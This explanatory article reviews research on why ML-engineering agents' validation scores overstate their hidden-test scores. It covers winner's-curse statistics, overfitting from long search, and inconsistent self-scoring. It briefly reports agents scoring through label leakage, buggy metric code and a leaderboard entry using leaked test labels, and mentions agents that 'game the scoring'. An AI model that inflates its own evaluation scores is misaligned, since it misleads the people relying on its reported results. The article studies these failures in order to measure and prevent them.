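# Validation Scores and Hidden-Test Scores of AI Agents That Optimize Machine Learning Systems: How Large the Gaps Are and What Predicts Them

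## What is compared: the score an agent sees and the score it does not

Machine learning systems learn from examples and are usually judged on examples they did not learn from. AI agents now do much of the work of building these systems. Such an agent is a language model that uses tools to write a program, run it, read the output, and write another. Given a dataset and a goal, such as detecting cancer in tissue images, it can train dozens of candidate models in a day and keep the one that scores best.

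An agent that optimizes a machine learning system guides its work by the validation score, which is the score on data it can query repeatedly. Some papers call this data the development, search or hill-climbing set. Users care how the model does on data that nobody tuned it on, which benchmark designers estimate with a hidden-test score, the score on data whose results the agent does not see while it works. The hidden-test score is often lower than the validation score. Agents also sometimes submit one candidate when another they had already built would have done better on the hidden data. Researchers have measured both effects since 2024 and disagree about the causes.

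### The loop

Many of these agents descend from AIDE, a program that searches over complete machine learning scripts. According to *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AIDE keeps a tree of candidate scripts and adds to it by drafting a new script, debugging a broken one, or making a single change to a working one. Each script trains a model on part of the training data, scores it on the rest, and prints the validation score. A language model reads the printout, extracts the score and flags any bug. After a few initial drafts, AIDE repairs broken scripts (up to a fixed depth) and improves the working script with the best validation score. When time runs out, it submits the script with the best validation score. The hidden test set is used only at that point.

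So the validation score is used both to guide the search and to select the final candidate. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, plain AIDE executed about 145 scripts per run, but 84% crashed and 13% finished cleanly, leaving only about 20 usable validation scores to choose from.

AIDE replaces its current best solution only when another gets a higher validation score, so the best validation score never falls during a run, although the hidden-test score of the selected solution can. Bespoke Labs, a company that publishes agent benchmarks, plots the two scores side by side for a single run of the model Claude Fable 5.1 and notes that the hidden-test score may drop if the agent overfits its validation data.

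### MLE-bench

Much of the evidence comes from *MLE-bench*, in which Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into an offline test for agents. Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. The researchers started from 5,673 competitions, dropped those organized by Kaggle users, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They rated 22 of the final 75 as low in complexity (an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding training time), 38 as medium and 15 as high.

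Running all 75 competitions is expensive, so many papers use a subset. The 22 low-complexity competitions make up MLE-bench Lite, which needs 158 GB of data against 3.3 TB for the full set. Another subset, MLE-bench-30, appeared in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and has 5 low, 20 medium and 5 high-complexity tasks. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for its broader spread of difficulty. The choice of subset changes scores a lot. On the public leaderboard in the *MLE-bench* repository, one agent running on GPT-5 has a medal rate of 68% on Lite and 35% on the full set.

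Kaggle splits its test data into a public part, which gives contestants a live score, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) explains that Kaggle does this because, with enough submissions, a contestant could use the live score to work out the test labels. Chan and colleagues gave agents on MLE-bench no live score. Human contestants can often submit up to five times a day and see a public score each time, but an agent can only ask a local server whether its file has the right format.

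An agent on MLE-bench has to make its own validation data out of the training set. The agent or its designer decides how many examples to hold back, which ones, and whether to score every candidate on the same ones. Holding back more gives a steadier score but leaves less data for training. Some designs instead use a separate grading service that keeps the validation labels and returns scores, as in Chen, Peng and colleagues' *Pro² Agent* (2026). Kaggle often keeps its test sets private even after a competition ends. In those cases Chan and colleagues split a new test set from the public training data, normally 10% of it, so the hidden test set usually comes from the same original data as the agent's training set.

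MLE-bench results come in two main units. The medal rate is the share of runs whose hidden-test score would have won at least a bronze medal in the original competition. Bronze means the top 40% of teams in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 where there were 250 to 999, and the top 10% above that. The percentile rank is the agent's simulated position on the human leaderboard,

P = (N − R) / (N − 1) × 100,

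where N is the number of entries and R is the agent's rank, with 1 the best. Rank 101 among 1,001 entries gives a percentile rank of 90.

In 2024 the best system that Chan and colleagues tried, OpenAI's o1-preview running inside AIDE, had a medal rate of 16.9%. Chen and colleagues have since reached 70.7% on all 75 competitions in the standard 24 hours and 76.0% in 48 hours. The 48-hour result was the highest in their comparison, which leaves out entries that used feedback from the test set. They ran each time budget once, and the two results differ by four competitions. The top entry on the public leaderboard, from February 2026, is slightly higher at 77.8%, but it is flagged for known leakage, which means its developers disclosed that the agent used leaked test labels. On Lite, the agent in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reached 81.8%. On MLE-bench-30,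 Hambardzumyan and colleagues report a mean percentile rank, rather than a medal rate, of 81.5 after 24 hours and 83.1 after 72.

### Two quantities that papers call "the gap"

Score drop is the chosen candidate's validation score minus its hidden-test score, so it is positive when the validation score was too favorable. Selection loss is how much worse the submitted candidate does on the hidden test than the best candidate the agent had found. To measure it, researchers compare the submitted candidate with the one chosen by oracle selection, which uses the hidden-test scores that a real agent cannot see.

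An invented example with five candidates:

| Candidate | Validation accuracy (%) | Hidden-test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| B | 83.5 | 80.0 |
| C | 84.0 | 82.0 |
| D | 86.0 | 81.5 |
| E | 85.0 | 81.0 |

The agent submits D, which has the best validation score. The score drop is 86.0 − 81.5 = 4.5 points. Oracle selection would have picked C, so the selection loss is 82.0 − 81.5 = 0.5 points. If a bug in the scoring code added ten points to every validation score, the score drop would be 14.5 points, but the selection loss would still be 0.5 because the order of the candidates would not change. Without the bug, if D had scored 86.0 on the hidden test and C had scored 90.0, the score drop would be zero and the selection loss would be 4 points.

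Someone deciding whether a model is good enough to deploy needs to know the score drop, while someone trying to get the most out of a fixed amount of search cares about selection loss.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured both scores on the same runs. The benchmark has 26 long engineering tasks, six of them in machine learning, scored on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable. On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, final submissions from fourteen models scored 18 points higher on the cases the agents could test against than on hidden ones. The visible scores therefore overstated how good the work was. The agents still chose well among their own versions, since the one they submitted was on average less than 2 points below the best from the same run.

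The two quantities are related, however. Cole and colleagues also picked the attempt with the best visible score from eight separate attempts by the same model at the same task. This gained 6.4 points over a random attempt, about half of what oracle selection would have gained, so selecting by visible score lost far more between whole runs than within one. The method recovered less of the oracle's gain on tasks where the visible scores overstated the hidden ones more (a rank correlation of −0.81 across tasks).

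Selection loss also occurs on MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues graded the attempt AIDE currently ranked best every hour during 100-hour runs. The number of medals sometimes fell, which they attributed to AIDE's imperfect way of choosing its best attempt. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) used oracle selection to measure the loss at 9 to 13 medal-rate points.

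Some headline figures also involve oracle selection, where attempts are chosen by their hidden-test results. When Chan and colleagues let o1-preview try each competition eight times and counted a medal if any attempt won one, the medal rate rose from 16.9% to 34.1%. *ScienceFlow* (2026) distinguishes this kind of rate from the average medal rate per run. Its agent won a medal in at least one of three runs on 72.0% of the competitions, while its average rate per run was 70.2%, according to Chen and colleagues' table. For a similar reason, *Praxist* (2026) does not compare its results with the public leaderboard, whose entries average several runs under other conditions.

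### Why the units do not convert

A score drop is usually measured in the task's own metric, such as accuracy, while selection loss on MLE-bench is often measured in medal-rate or percentile-rank points. These units can't be converted into one another, so a 10-point gap in one is not necessarily worse than a 3-point gap in another.

Ko and colleagues report that in the competition on English text normalization (turning written forms like "3 kg" into the words a person would speak), an accuracy of 0.964 ranks at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th, so a gain of 2.6 accuracy points raises a submission by 41 percentile points. Where human scores are more spread out, the same gain might barely change the percentile. In their cactus-identification task, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0, and a submission scoring 0.99996 ranks at the 87.7th percentile and gets no medal.

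Medals add a threshold, so a drop that leaves a submission on the same side of the bronze line does not change the medal rate, while a tiny drop across the line loses the medal. Medal counts are therefore noisy when there are few tasks and few runs. Ko and colleagues ran 17 tasks three times each, so a single run moved the gold medal rate by about 2 percentage points, and one competition with only 50 teams supplied more than half of the golds. Medals and percentile rank can also put agents in opposite orders. Plain AIDE won gold in 11.8% of runs and a variant that merges several candidates into one did so in 5.9%, but the variant's mean percentile rank was about ten points higher.

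Both Ko and colleagues and Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer percentile rank because it avoids the threshold, but the same difference in score can be a large or small difference in rank, depending on where the human scores cluster. OWE-Bench uses a different unit, points tied to an estimated ceiling for each task. The findings that carry over between papers are the sign of a gap, how the gap changes with the number of attempts or the amount of data, and comparisons within one study.

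### Four places a gap can come from

Evaluation noise is random or inconsistent variation in the validation score, caused by small samples, changing data splits, random seeds or faulty scoring code. Adaptive overfitting happens when repeated adjustments to validation scores fit a model to the particular examples in the validation set. Leakage or exploitation raises the score without improving the model, either because information from validation or test examples reaches the training process or because the agent games the scoring. Hidden data that differ from the visible data, such as vibration recordings from machines absent from the training data, can lower the score of a model that was truly good on the visible data.

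These can occur together, and they can occur without a gap. In one of the Lite competitions, the task is to predict which requests for free pizza succeeded, and according to a warning in the *MLE-bench* repository, a data field naming the giver reveals the answer. A model that uses this field gets a near-perfect score on both validation and hidden data, so this serious leak causes no score drop.

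### Picking the best of k

Some drop from the validation score to the hidden-test score appears even when nobody does anything wrong, because the agent reports the highest of several noisy validation scores. The expected size of this drop can be calculated.

Suppose an agent has k = 50 candidates, all with a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and scores each on n = 1,000 validation examples. The standard error of each score (the typical size of its random deviation from the truth) is

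√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126,

or about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 50 such scores lies on average 2.25 standard errors above the true value. That is 2.8 points. The agent reports 82.8%, the hidden test gives about 80%, and the whole difference is luck. With 50,000 validation examples the standard error shrinks to 0.18 points, and the best of 50 looks only 0.4 points too good.

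The same calculation for other cases gives the expected excess, in accuracy points, of the best validation score over a true accuracy of 80%:

| Equally good candidates | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The number of candidates affects the gap less than people tend to expect. Increasing the candidates from 50 to 1,000 adds 1.3 points to the gap when there are 1,000 examples, while cutting the examples from 50,000 to 1,000 adds 2.4 points when there are 50 candidates.

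In practice the candidates are rarely independent. An agent makes most of them by small edits to an earlier one, and all of them may face the same validation examples, so they tend to get the same examples right and wrong. An easy validation set raises every candidate's score, and this shared luck cannot help one candidate beat another, so selection favors only the luck they do not share. Two unrelated classifiers with 80% accuracy would differ on 32% of examples, with one right and the other wrong. If two similar ones differ on only 3.2%, their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the part of the standard error that is not shared falls from 1.3 to 0.4 points, and the excess for the best of 50 falls from 2.8 points to 0.9. The shared luck still moves all the scores up or down together by a typical 1.2 points, so a single run can show a score drop or rise of about that size without any selection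 effect.

Candidates also differ in real quality, so choosing by validation score is worthwhile even though the winning score is inflated. If the true accuracies of 50 independent candidates vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each candidate is again scored on 1,000 examples, the best validation score will be about 7.3 points above the average candidate. About 6.2 of those points come from real differences in quality and 1.1 from luck.

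All of this assumes that the 50 candidates are fixed before any are scored. If an agent uses each score to decide what to try next, the gap between its validation score and its true score can be larger than the table shows. The extra gap is called "adaptive overfitting".

The same arithmetic applies to the hidden test, which complicates measuring selection loss. Suppose the 50 equally good candidates are scored on a hidden test of 1,000 examples. Oracle selection picks the one that got luckiest on that test, at about 82.8%, while the submitted candidate averages 80%. The measured selection loss is 2.8 points, although no better candidate existed. Some of the 9 to 13 medal-rate points that Toledo and colleagues found probably come from this effect, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on what a perfect selection rule could recover.

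## The view that longer search overfits the validation score

An agent that keeps adjusting its programs to the same validation data may fit quirks that don't appear in other data. On this view, the longer the agent searches, the more of its apparent progress comes from such quirks, until its performance on new data stalls or falls. The best evidence comes from a study that Toledo and colleagues at Meta and two universities presented at NeurIPS 2025. They built AIRA-dojo, a framework for running research agents, and used it to vary how an agent searches while keeping the rest of the setup fixed. They concluded that their agents overfit systematically.

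### How the agents search

Toledo and colleagues describe a research agent as a search over a graph. Each node is a program that trains a model and writes predictions, and each edge links a program to one that the language model made from it. Five choices define an agent: a fitness function that estimates how good a program is, a rule for picking the next program to work on, a set of operations (draft, debug, improve, merge two programs), a rule for picking the operation, and a stopping rule.

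The agents use 5-fold cross-validation to compute fitness. The program divides the labeled training data into five parts, trains five models on four parts each, and averages their scores on the parts left out. Every labeled example serves once as validation data, so the sampling error is roughly √5, or 2.2, times smaller than with a single held-out fifth. The result is more informative because these agents had a more reliable validation score than many simpler designs provide.

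One weakness, though, is that each program contains its own code for making the folds and computing the metric. The prompts include an instruction to keep the evaluation consistent across programs, but nothing enforces it. As in AIDE, a language model (here GPT-4o) then reads the score from the printed output.

The study compares three search policies. The greedy policy is the AIDE loop, which always builds on the best-scoring program. The tree-search policy (Monte Carlo tree search) starts at the root of the graph and repeatedly moves to the child v of the current node u with the highest value of

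Q(v) + c √( log N(u) / (N(v) + ε) ),

where Q(v) is the mean fitness of the programs found so far on that branch, N counts visits, ε is a small constant, and c sets how strongly the search favors neglected branches. The evolutionary policy keeps a population of fixed size. It picks parents with probability proportional to their fitness, improves one or merges two, and puts the offspring in place of the weakest members. Under all three policies the agent submits the program with the highest validation score.

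The study's four main agents are AIDE with its original operations and three agents that each pair one policy with rewritten operations, called the AIRA operators. The rewritten prompts have the language model start with simple ideas and move to complex ones, and show it notes only on closely related attempts. Each agent had 24 hours and one GPU for each of the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite. With DeepSeek R1, the researchers ran each agent 20 times per competition. Chan and colleagues recommend at least three runs, but Toledo and colleagues show that with so few, the ranking of agents can change by chance.

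### Apparent and real progress over 24 hours

Toledo and colleagues calculated two medal rates for the program AIDE would have submitted if stopped at each point in the 24 hours. The perceived medal rate is based on whether the program's validation score would have won a medal if it were the hidden-test score. The actual medal rate uses the real hidden-test score. Averaged over the 20 runs per competition, AIDE's perceived rate rose throughout the 24 hours, while its actual rate leveled off and then fell slightly. The gap between the two rates was smaller for the three agents with AIRA operators.

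The overfitting view predicts the widening gap, but picking the best of several noisy scores would also widen it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that score better. By their figures, going from 4 to 16 equally good candidates raises the amount by which the best score is expected to exceed real accuracy from 1.03 to 1.77 standard errors, while real accuracy stays the same. The slip in the actual medal rate is harder to explain this way.

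### Replacing the validation score with the test score

To find out what the validation score costs an agent, Toledo and colleagues compared three arrangements.

1. The agent uses validation scores both to guide the search and to choose the program it submits. This is the standard practice.
2. The agent searches with validation scores, and the researchers then go through all the programs it produced and choose the one with the best hidden-test score. The search is the same as before, so any improvement comes from the final choice.
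3. The hidden-test score guides the search and also decides the final choice. No real agent could do this.

Going from validation scores throughout to test scores throughout raised the medal rate of every agent:

| Agent | Gain in medal rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Tree search, AIRA operators | 9.4 |
| Evolutionary, AIRA operators | 12.4 |
| Greedy, AIRA operators | 15 |
| AIDE (greedy, original operators) | 16.6 |

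These are large amounts. AIDE won a medal in about 40% of its runs, so the 16.6 points are roughly two fifths of its medal rate.

Most of the gain came from the choice of final submission. When the agents searched on validation scores but the researchers chose the submission by test score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 11.6 points (the paper's introduction gives 9 to 13). This closed the whole gap for the tree-search and evolutionary agents and more than 60% of it for the two greedy agents.

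That result is evidence against the strong version of the overfitting view, which holds that relying on validation scores makes the search itself find worse programs. The tree-search and evolutionary agents, guided only by validation scores, produced programs about as good as those they found when guided by test scores, but they submitted worse ones. The greedy agents do seem to have lost up to about 6 points during the search, plausibly because they put nearly all their effort into whichever program currently scores best. If that program scored well by luck, everything built on it starts from a poor base. The other two kinds of agent spread their effort over several programs.

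Toledo and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, which was to take the k programs with the highest validation scores and count the one that did best on the hidden test. With k = 3 the agents gained "an additional 10 %". If that means points of medal rate, like the paper's other figures, it is about as much as the full oracle recovers. This method also did better than counting the best of k randomly drawn programs, especially for the tree-search and evolutionary agents. The validation score therefore helps identify good programs, but it is not precise enough to pick out the best one from a small group at the top.

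An engineer copying this would need a second labeled dataset to compare the three finalists. Part of the gain would still be luck, because the best of three equally good programs scores on average 0.85 standard errors above its true value, or about 1.1 accuracy points on 1,000 test examples.

### How much of the oracle's advantage is luck

The 9 to 11.6 points from oracle selection have the same problem. The oracle's pick scores at least as well on the hidden test as the truly best program does, so the measured selection loss is an upper limit on the real loss.

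*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper about randomized experiments, makes the general argument using two treatments with the same true effect. Because the maximum is a convex function, Jensen's inequality implies that the higher of the two noisy estimates is on average at least as high as the true effect, so the apparent winner looks too good. The paper distinguishes this inflation from regret, which depends only on which treatment the experimenter picked, not on its estimated effect. Regret is what matters to someone who wants a better selection rule for agents, but the oracle figures include both regret and inflation.

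A medal threshold can make the inflation look very big. Suppose an agent has produced 16 programs, all with a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and the hidden test has 1,000 examples. (Hambardzumyan and colleagues put an agent that runs one experiment at a time at roughly 1 to 20 candidates a day on compute-heavy tasks, so 16 is a realistic number.) Suppose also that the bronze line is at 81.5%. All the programs are equally good, so the agent can't choose badly and the real selection loss is zero. The measured loss depends on how similar the programs' errors are:

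| | Submitted program | Oracle's pick | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unrelated errors | 80.0% | 82.2% | 2.2 points |
| Medal rate, unrelated errors | 12% | 87% | 75 points |
| Accuracy, errors correlated at 0.9 | 80.0% | 80.7% | 0.7 points |
| Medal rate, errors correlated at 0.9 | 12% | 26% | 14 points |

The submitted program wins a medal 12% of the time because chance in the test set sometimes raises its score above the medal threshold. The oracle wins a medal whenever any of the 16 programs scores above the threshold. The rows with correlated errors are closer to a real run, where most programs are edits of earlier ones. Even in those rows, a difference of 0.7 accuracy points lowers the medal rate by 14 points, a larger loss than Toledo and colleagues measured with real programs.

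Luck need not account for their whole result. The 14 points depend on the invented bronze line, and with the line at 85% neither the agent nor the oracle would win anything. Real programs also differ in quality, and some of the oracle's picks were surely better than what the agent submitted. It is unknown how much of the 9 to 11.6 points is real.

The winner's validation score is most inflated when many candidates are nearly tied. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), which develops a statistical correction for this bias, notes that it shrinks as the winner's lead over the other candidates grows. An agent that spends hours making small edits to one good program ends up with many near ties.

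Choosing the winner on one part of the hidden data and scoring it on another avoids the inflation. Hu and Tang did this in experiments where language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, they picked the best rewrite on a small set of examples and then checked it on separate ones. When they used 16 examples to choose, the winner's advantage over the average rewrite was 1% to 51% as large on the separate examples as on those 16, depending on the setting. Most Kaggle test sets contain far more than 16 examples, so the shrinkage in MLE-bench should be milder. The same split would still have given Toledo and colleagues a better estimate of selection loss, though the oracle's choice would have been noisier.

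In the real Lite competitions, a small difference in score near the bronze line can decide whether a run wins a medal. According to the *MLE-bench* repository, three of the 22 competitions have very little difference between the top score and the median. On one of these, a tabular-data contest from December 2021, Toledo and colleagues ran their greedy agent 20 times with OpenAI's o3 model. Seven runs won gold and the other 13 won no medal. In that set of runs, the agent won medals between 30% and 75% of the time on nine of the 22 competitions, and on these a slightly different choice of program could easily change the outcome. A change of 10 percentage points in the average medal rate is equivalent to the agent going from never winning a medal to always winning one on about two of the 22 competitions.

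The threshold can also hide a loss. The agent never won a medal on five of the 22 competitions, and on those it could have discarded much better programs without changing the medal rate, as long as those programs also missed bronze.

### Runs longer than a day

If search overfits, running it longer should eventually lower hidden-test scores. Toledo and colleagues mention runs of up to five days, but their detailed results cover 90 hours, with ten runs per competition. AIDE's medal rate stayed flat after the first day. The greedy and tree-search agents with AIRA operators kept improving and stayed close together until about hour 50, when the tree-search agent began to decline. The greedy agent peaked at about 53%, 6 points above the best result at 24 hours, and then declined too. The perceived medal rates kept climbing throughout. By the end, the gap between perceived and actual medal rates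 was about as wide for both agents as for AIDE.

This is the strongest evidence for the overfitting view in the paper. The AIRA operators kept the gap small for a day, but it widened with more time. The curves follow the programs the agents would have submitted, so the oracle's luck doesn't affect them. The size of the fall is less certain. The standard error of a 20-run average on Lite is about 1.5 points, so for ten runs it is around 2. The 53% is also the highest point on a noisy curve, so some decline afterward would be likely even if underlying performance stayed the same.

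Could an agent's real score fall simply because it picks lucky winners? Not if the programs keep coming from the same pool. In Hu and Tang's model, when each candidate's error is independent, the real share of the winner's measured advantage is

h² = s² / (s² + e²),

where s is the spread in the candidates' true quality and e is the noise in their scores. This share doesn't depend on the number of candidates. With more of them the winner's measured advantage grows, and its real advantage grows in proportion. The actual curve should then rise ever more slowly, or stay flat if the candidates are all equally good. For it to fall, the later programs must be worse than the earlier ones, or their scores must flatter them more.

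Longer search can overfit the validation score if the agent starts accepting harmful edits. When an edit makes a program worse by one standard error of the measured difference, noise will still make the program score higher on fresh validation data about 16% of the time, and the agent will keep the edit. In those cases the measured gain averages about half a standard error, although the program got worse by a full one. If most edits are harmful, an agent that keeps whatever scores better can make the program worse over time while recording a gain for every edit it keeps.

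Hu and Tang found that most edits were harmful in their setting. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewritten instructions improved on the version they were meant to replace. But their experiments used fairly small models rewriting short instructions, so the proportions may not be the same for an agent improving a Kaggle solution. They also point out that reusing the same validation examples may slow the drift, because a program that was selected through luck on those examples is hard to beat on them.

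Another possible cause is adaptive overfitting in the strict sense. A third is a bug in a program's scoring code that gives it an impossibly good result, after which the agent builds on that program and eventually submits it. All three would make the perceived score rise while the actual score falls. Toledo and colleagues define the generalization gap as any difference between validation and test scores, and their experiments don't separate these causes. Their data show that longer search can hurt when each program does its own scoring, but not that memorizing the validation examples is the reason.

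Newer agents don't always stall within a day. In September 2026, Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* gave agents 24 hours on each of 29 machine learning research tasks, and a separate grader returned only validation scores to them. The average hidden-test reward kept rising throughout. Muse Spark 1.3 had the largest share of runs still improving on the hidden test after hour 12, at about 79%. These averages can hide declines in single runs, such as the one in the Claude Fable 5.1 run whose validation and hidden-test scores the company plots. The company also cautions that a gap between validation and hidden-test results doesn't by itself prove overfitting.

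The comparison with the 2025 results is loose because the models are much stronger, the tasks are different, and the agents no longer compute the score that ranks their submissions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, who include several of Toledo's co-authors, have since tested the change in scoring directly. They found that the decline appeared again when agents did their own scoring, and they attribute it to evaluation noise.

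## The view that inconsistent scoring causes the gap

Hambardzumyan and colleagues think that Toledo and colleagues' agents got worse on long runs because each program computed its own validation score. On their account, the agents compared scores that weren't comparable, kept programs whose scores were lucky or wrong, and built on those programs, but didn't memorize the validation examples.

Scoring every program on the same examples with the same code would test which view is right. If the agents were overfitting, the decline should remain, and might get worse, because they would now be adjusting their programs to a single fixed target. If inconsistent scoring caused the decline, the decline should disappear. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran this test with a new agent they built, AIRA2.

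### How a program's own score goes wrong

Their clearest example comes from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, or whether the person called it a tie. The metric is log loss, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to the correct outcome. A perfect model scores 0, and guessing one third for each outcome scores about 1.10. One of the agent's programs reported exactly 0. Its code stored the correct outcomes as text (the names of three columns) but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Because the two didn't match, the function returned 0 for any predictions, without an error message.

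No later program can beat a perfect score, so a greedy agent would keep building on this one until time ran out and then submit it, even though its model was unremarkable. Programs made by editing it would probably keep the scoring code and report 0 as well, so the agent couldn't tell good edits from bad ones.

Bugs like this can be rare and still do a lot of harm. If 1% of an agent's programs had one, the chance of at least one such program would be 18% in a run with 20 working programs and 63% in a run with 100. Because the agent submits the program with the highest score, one such program is enough to break the submission. Longer runs would therefore end in a broken submission more often. This pattern would look just like overfitting on a plot of hidden-test scores against time.

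Leakage can have the same effect. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from Google Cloud and the Korean university KAIST that improves a Kaggle program one block at a time. The researchers noticed that language models sometimes write programs that leak, so they had a language model check each program before it runs. The model extracts the code that prepares the data, looks for leakage, and rewrites the code if it finds any.

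To show why the checker matters, they switched it off on a competition about a fictional spaceship, where the task is to predict which passengers ended up in another dimension. The agent then refined its program as usual:

| | Validation accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Score drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 81.88 | 80.33 | 1.55 |
| After refinement, checker off | 86.77 | 73.43 | 13.34 |

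The language model had built input features from the labels. Those features worked on the validation examples, which came from the labeled training file, but the test file has no labels. The agent's validation score rose by 4.9 points, while its test score fell by 6.9.

Both rows come from the agent without the checker, on one competition, so they show how much damage a leak can do but not how much the checker helps on average. The closest comparison is a separate experiment in which the full agent, with the checker on, scored 80.91% on the same competition over five runs. Other leaks are much milder. Another program that Nam and colleagues show filled in missing ages and room-service bills with medians computed over the training and test passengers together, which is bad practice but would probably hardly change the score.

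*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long research tasks, includes one agent's notes on what went wrong when it had to choose training data for a language model. The agent scored 0.44 on a 50-example evaluation in its first round and 0.52 in its second. It took this for a real improvement and spent the next six rounds trying to match 0.52, with more than 20 minutes of GPU training in each. But the gain was about one standard error, which is 0.07 for a score of 0.52 on 50 examples. The agent also found that its scoring script had been returning stored results from earlier runs, which made some rounds look better or worse than they were. A consistent scoring script would have prevented the stale results, but the scores would still have been noisy because they came from only 50 examples.

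Changing the validation examples from one program to the next also makes comparisons noisier. Suppose one program has a true accuracy of 80%, another has 81%, and each is scored on 1,000 examples. If the programs get different random examples, the better one scores higher about 71% of the time. If they get the same examples and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, it scores higher about 96% of the time. With different examples, the agent would need ten times as many per program to do as well.

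This can't be the main problem for agents that cross-validate on all of their training data, as Toledo and colleagues' did, because every program is then scored on the same examples, however the folds are drawn. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the decline to both lucky splits and spurious successes, but for agents that cross-validate this way, bugs, leaks and differences in how programs compute the metric seem more likely causes than lucky splits.

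### Taking the scoring away from the agent

AIRA2 uses a procedure called Hidden Consistent Evaluation. Before a run starts, the researchers split the labeled training data once and keep the split for the whole run:

1. The agent gets 80% of the examples with their labels and trains on them.
2. Another 10%, the search part, provides the validation score. The agent never sees these labels, and code outside its control scores its predictions.
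3. The last 10%, the selection part, plays no role in the search. When the run ends, the program with the best score on this part becomes the submission.

The competition's hidden test set stays separate, as in other work on MLE-bench.

Hiding the labels would have stopped the spaceship leak, because a program that tried to build features from the missing labels would have crashed or scored badly right away. It would also have kept the chatbot bug from affecting the search, since the agent's own scoring code would no longer have mattered. It would not have stopped the leak through the medians, which needs only the inputs.

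The procedure takes away a fifth of the agent's labeled data, and AIRA2 doesn't retrain the winning program on the full set afterward. Someone also has to prepare the split for each task, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that an agent could do this. Scoring on a tenth of the data gives a standard error about 3.2 times as large as cross-validation on all of it. If the procedure helps despite these drawbacks, the problem it fixes must be bigger than ordinary sampling error.

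### Results with and without the procedure

AIRA2 runs an agent on each of eight GPUs in parallel. Each agent writes, runs and debugs a program before submitting it, and an evolutionary policy picks which earlier programs to build on. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 for 72 hours on each of the 30 competitions in MLE-bench-30, with three runs per competition, and then removed one component at a time. These runs used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. The higher percentile ranks of 81.5 and 83.1 come from a version with Gemini 3.1.

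The mean percentile ranks were:

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Independent attempts, no evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Only the second row lacks the procedure. Without it the system did 15.0 points worse at 24 hours and 19.7 points worse at 72 hours. The paper's text instead gives these differences as 13.0 and 18.4. The table is the safer source because it gives each score with its standard error (about 3.4 to 4.3 points for these two rows). Uneven numbers of runs may explain the mismatch. All the medal rates for the self-scoring agents are multiples of 1/101, but three runs on 30 competitions would make 90 runs. Some competitions therefore seem to have had extra runs, and those competitions would count for more in a simple average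 over runs.

The effect is large in both sets of figures. At 24 hours, letting the agents score themselves hurt performance as much as taking away seven of the eight GPUs, and by 72 hours it did more harm.

The gap was already 16.5 points after three hours. Slow overfitting would have had little time to build up by then, so the early gap fits better with faulty scores, which can mislead an agent from the first program on. Another possible reason is that the self-scoring agents tried fewer ideas, because an agent that cross-validates trains five models for each score and AIRA2 needs only one.

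Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that the self-scoring agents reproduced the earlier finding that performance peaks early and then degrades. In their table, the agents stopped improving, but the evidence that they got worse is weak. Between 24 and 72 hours, the agents' percentile rank fell by half a point, far less than its standard error, and their medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%.

With the procedure, the percentile rank rose by 4.2 points over the same period. About 70% of this rise came from six of the 30 competitions. The largest rise was in a contest to predict how appealing people find photos of pets, where the average rank went from 63 to 89. Only two competitions ended lower at 72 hours than at 24, each by about 2 points. If long search regularly damaged programs under this procedure, more competitions should have declined.

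The medal rates may indicate what kind of failure the procedure prevents. At 24 hours, the full system won gold in 32.2% of runs and the self-scoring version in 30.7%, but the self-scoring version's average percentile rank was 15 points lower. The full system won a medal of any kind in 57.8% of runs, against 46.5% for the self-scoring version. So the self-scoring agents' best runs were about as good, and they fell behind mostly in their weaker runs, as would happen if scoring errors were rare but disastrous. For example, the average would fall by 15 points if one run in five submitted a broken program in place of one that would have ranked around the 75th percentile. The standard errors of the medal rates are about 5 points, though, so the pattern could be partly chance.

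### Is any of the remaining gap memorization?

Fixing the scoring could have hidden overfitting instead of removing it, because the agent still queries the search part hundreds of times in some runs and might learn its quirks. To check this, Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared choosing the final program by its score on the search part, which had guided the agent, with choosing it by its score on the untouched selection part. If the agent had overfitted the search part, choosing by the selection part should give clearly better programs. The difference was marginal, and hidden-test performance kept rising even when they chose by the search part. They concluded that the decline in earlier work came from inconsistent evaluation, and that the agents hadn't memorized data.

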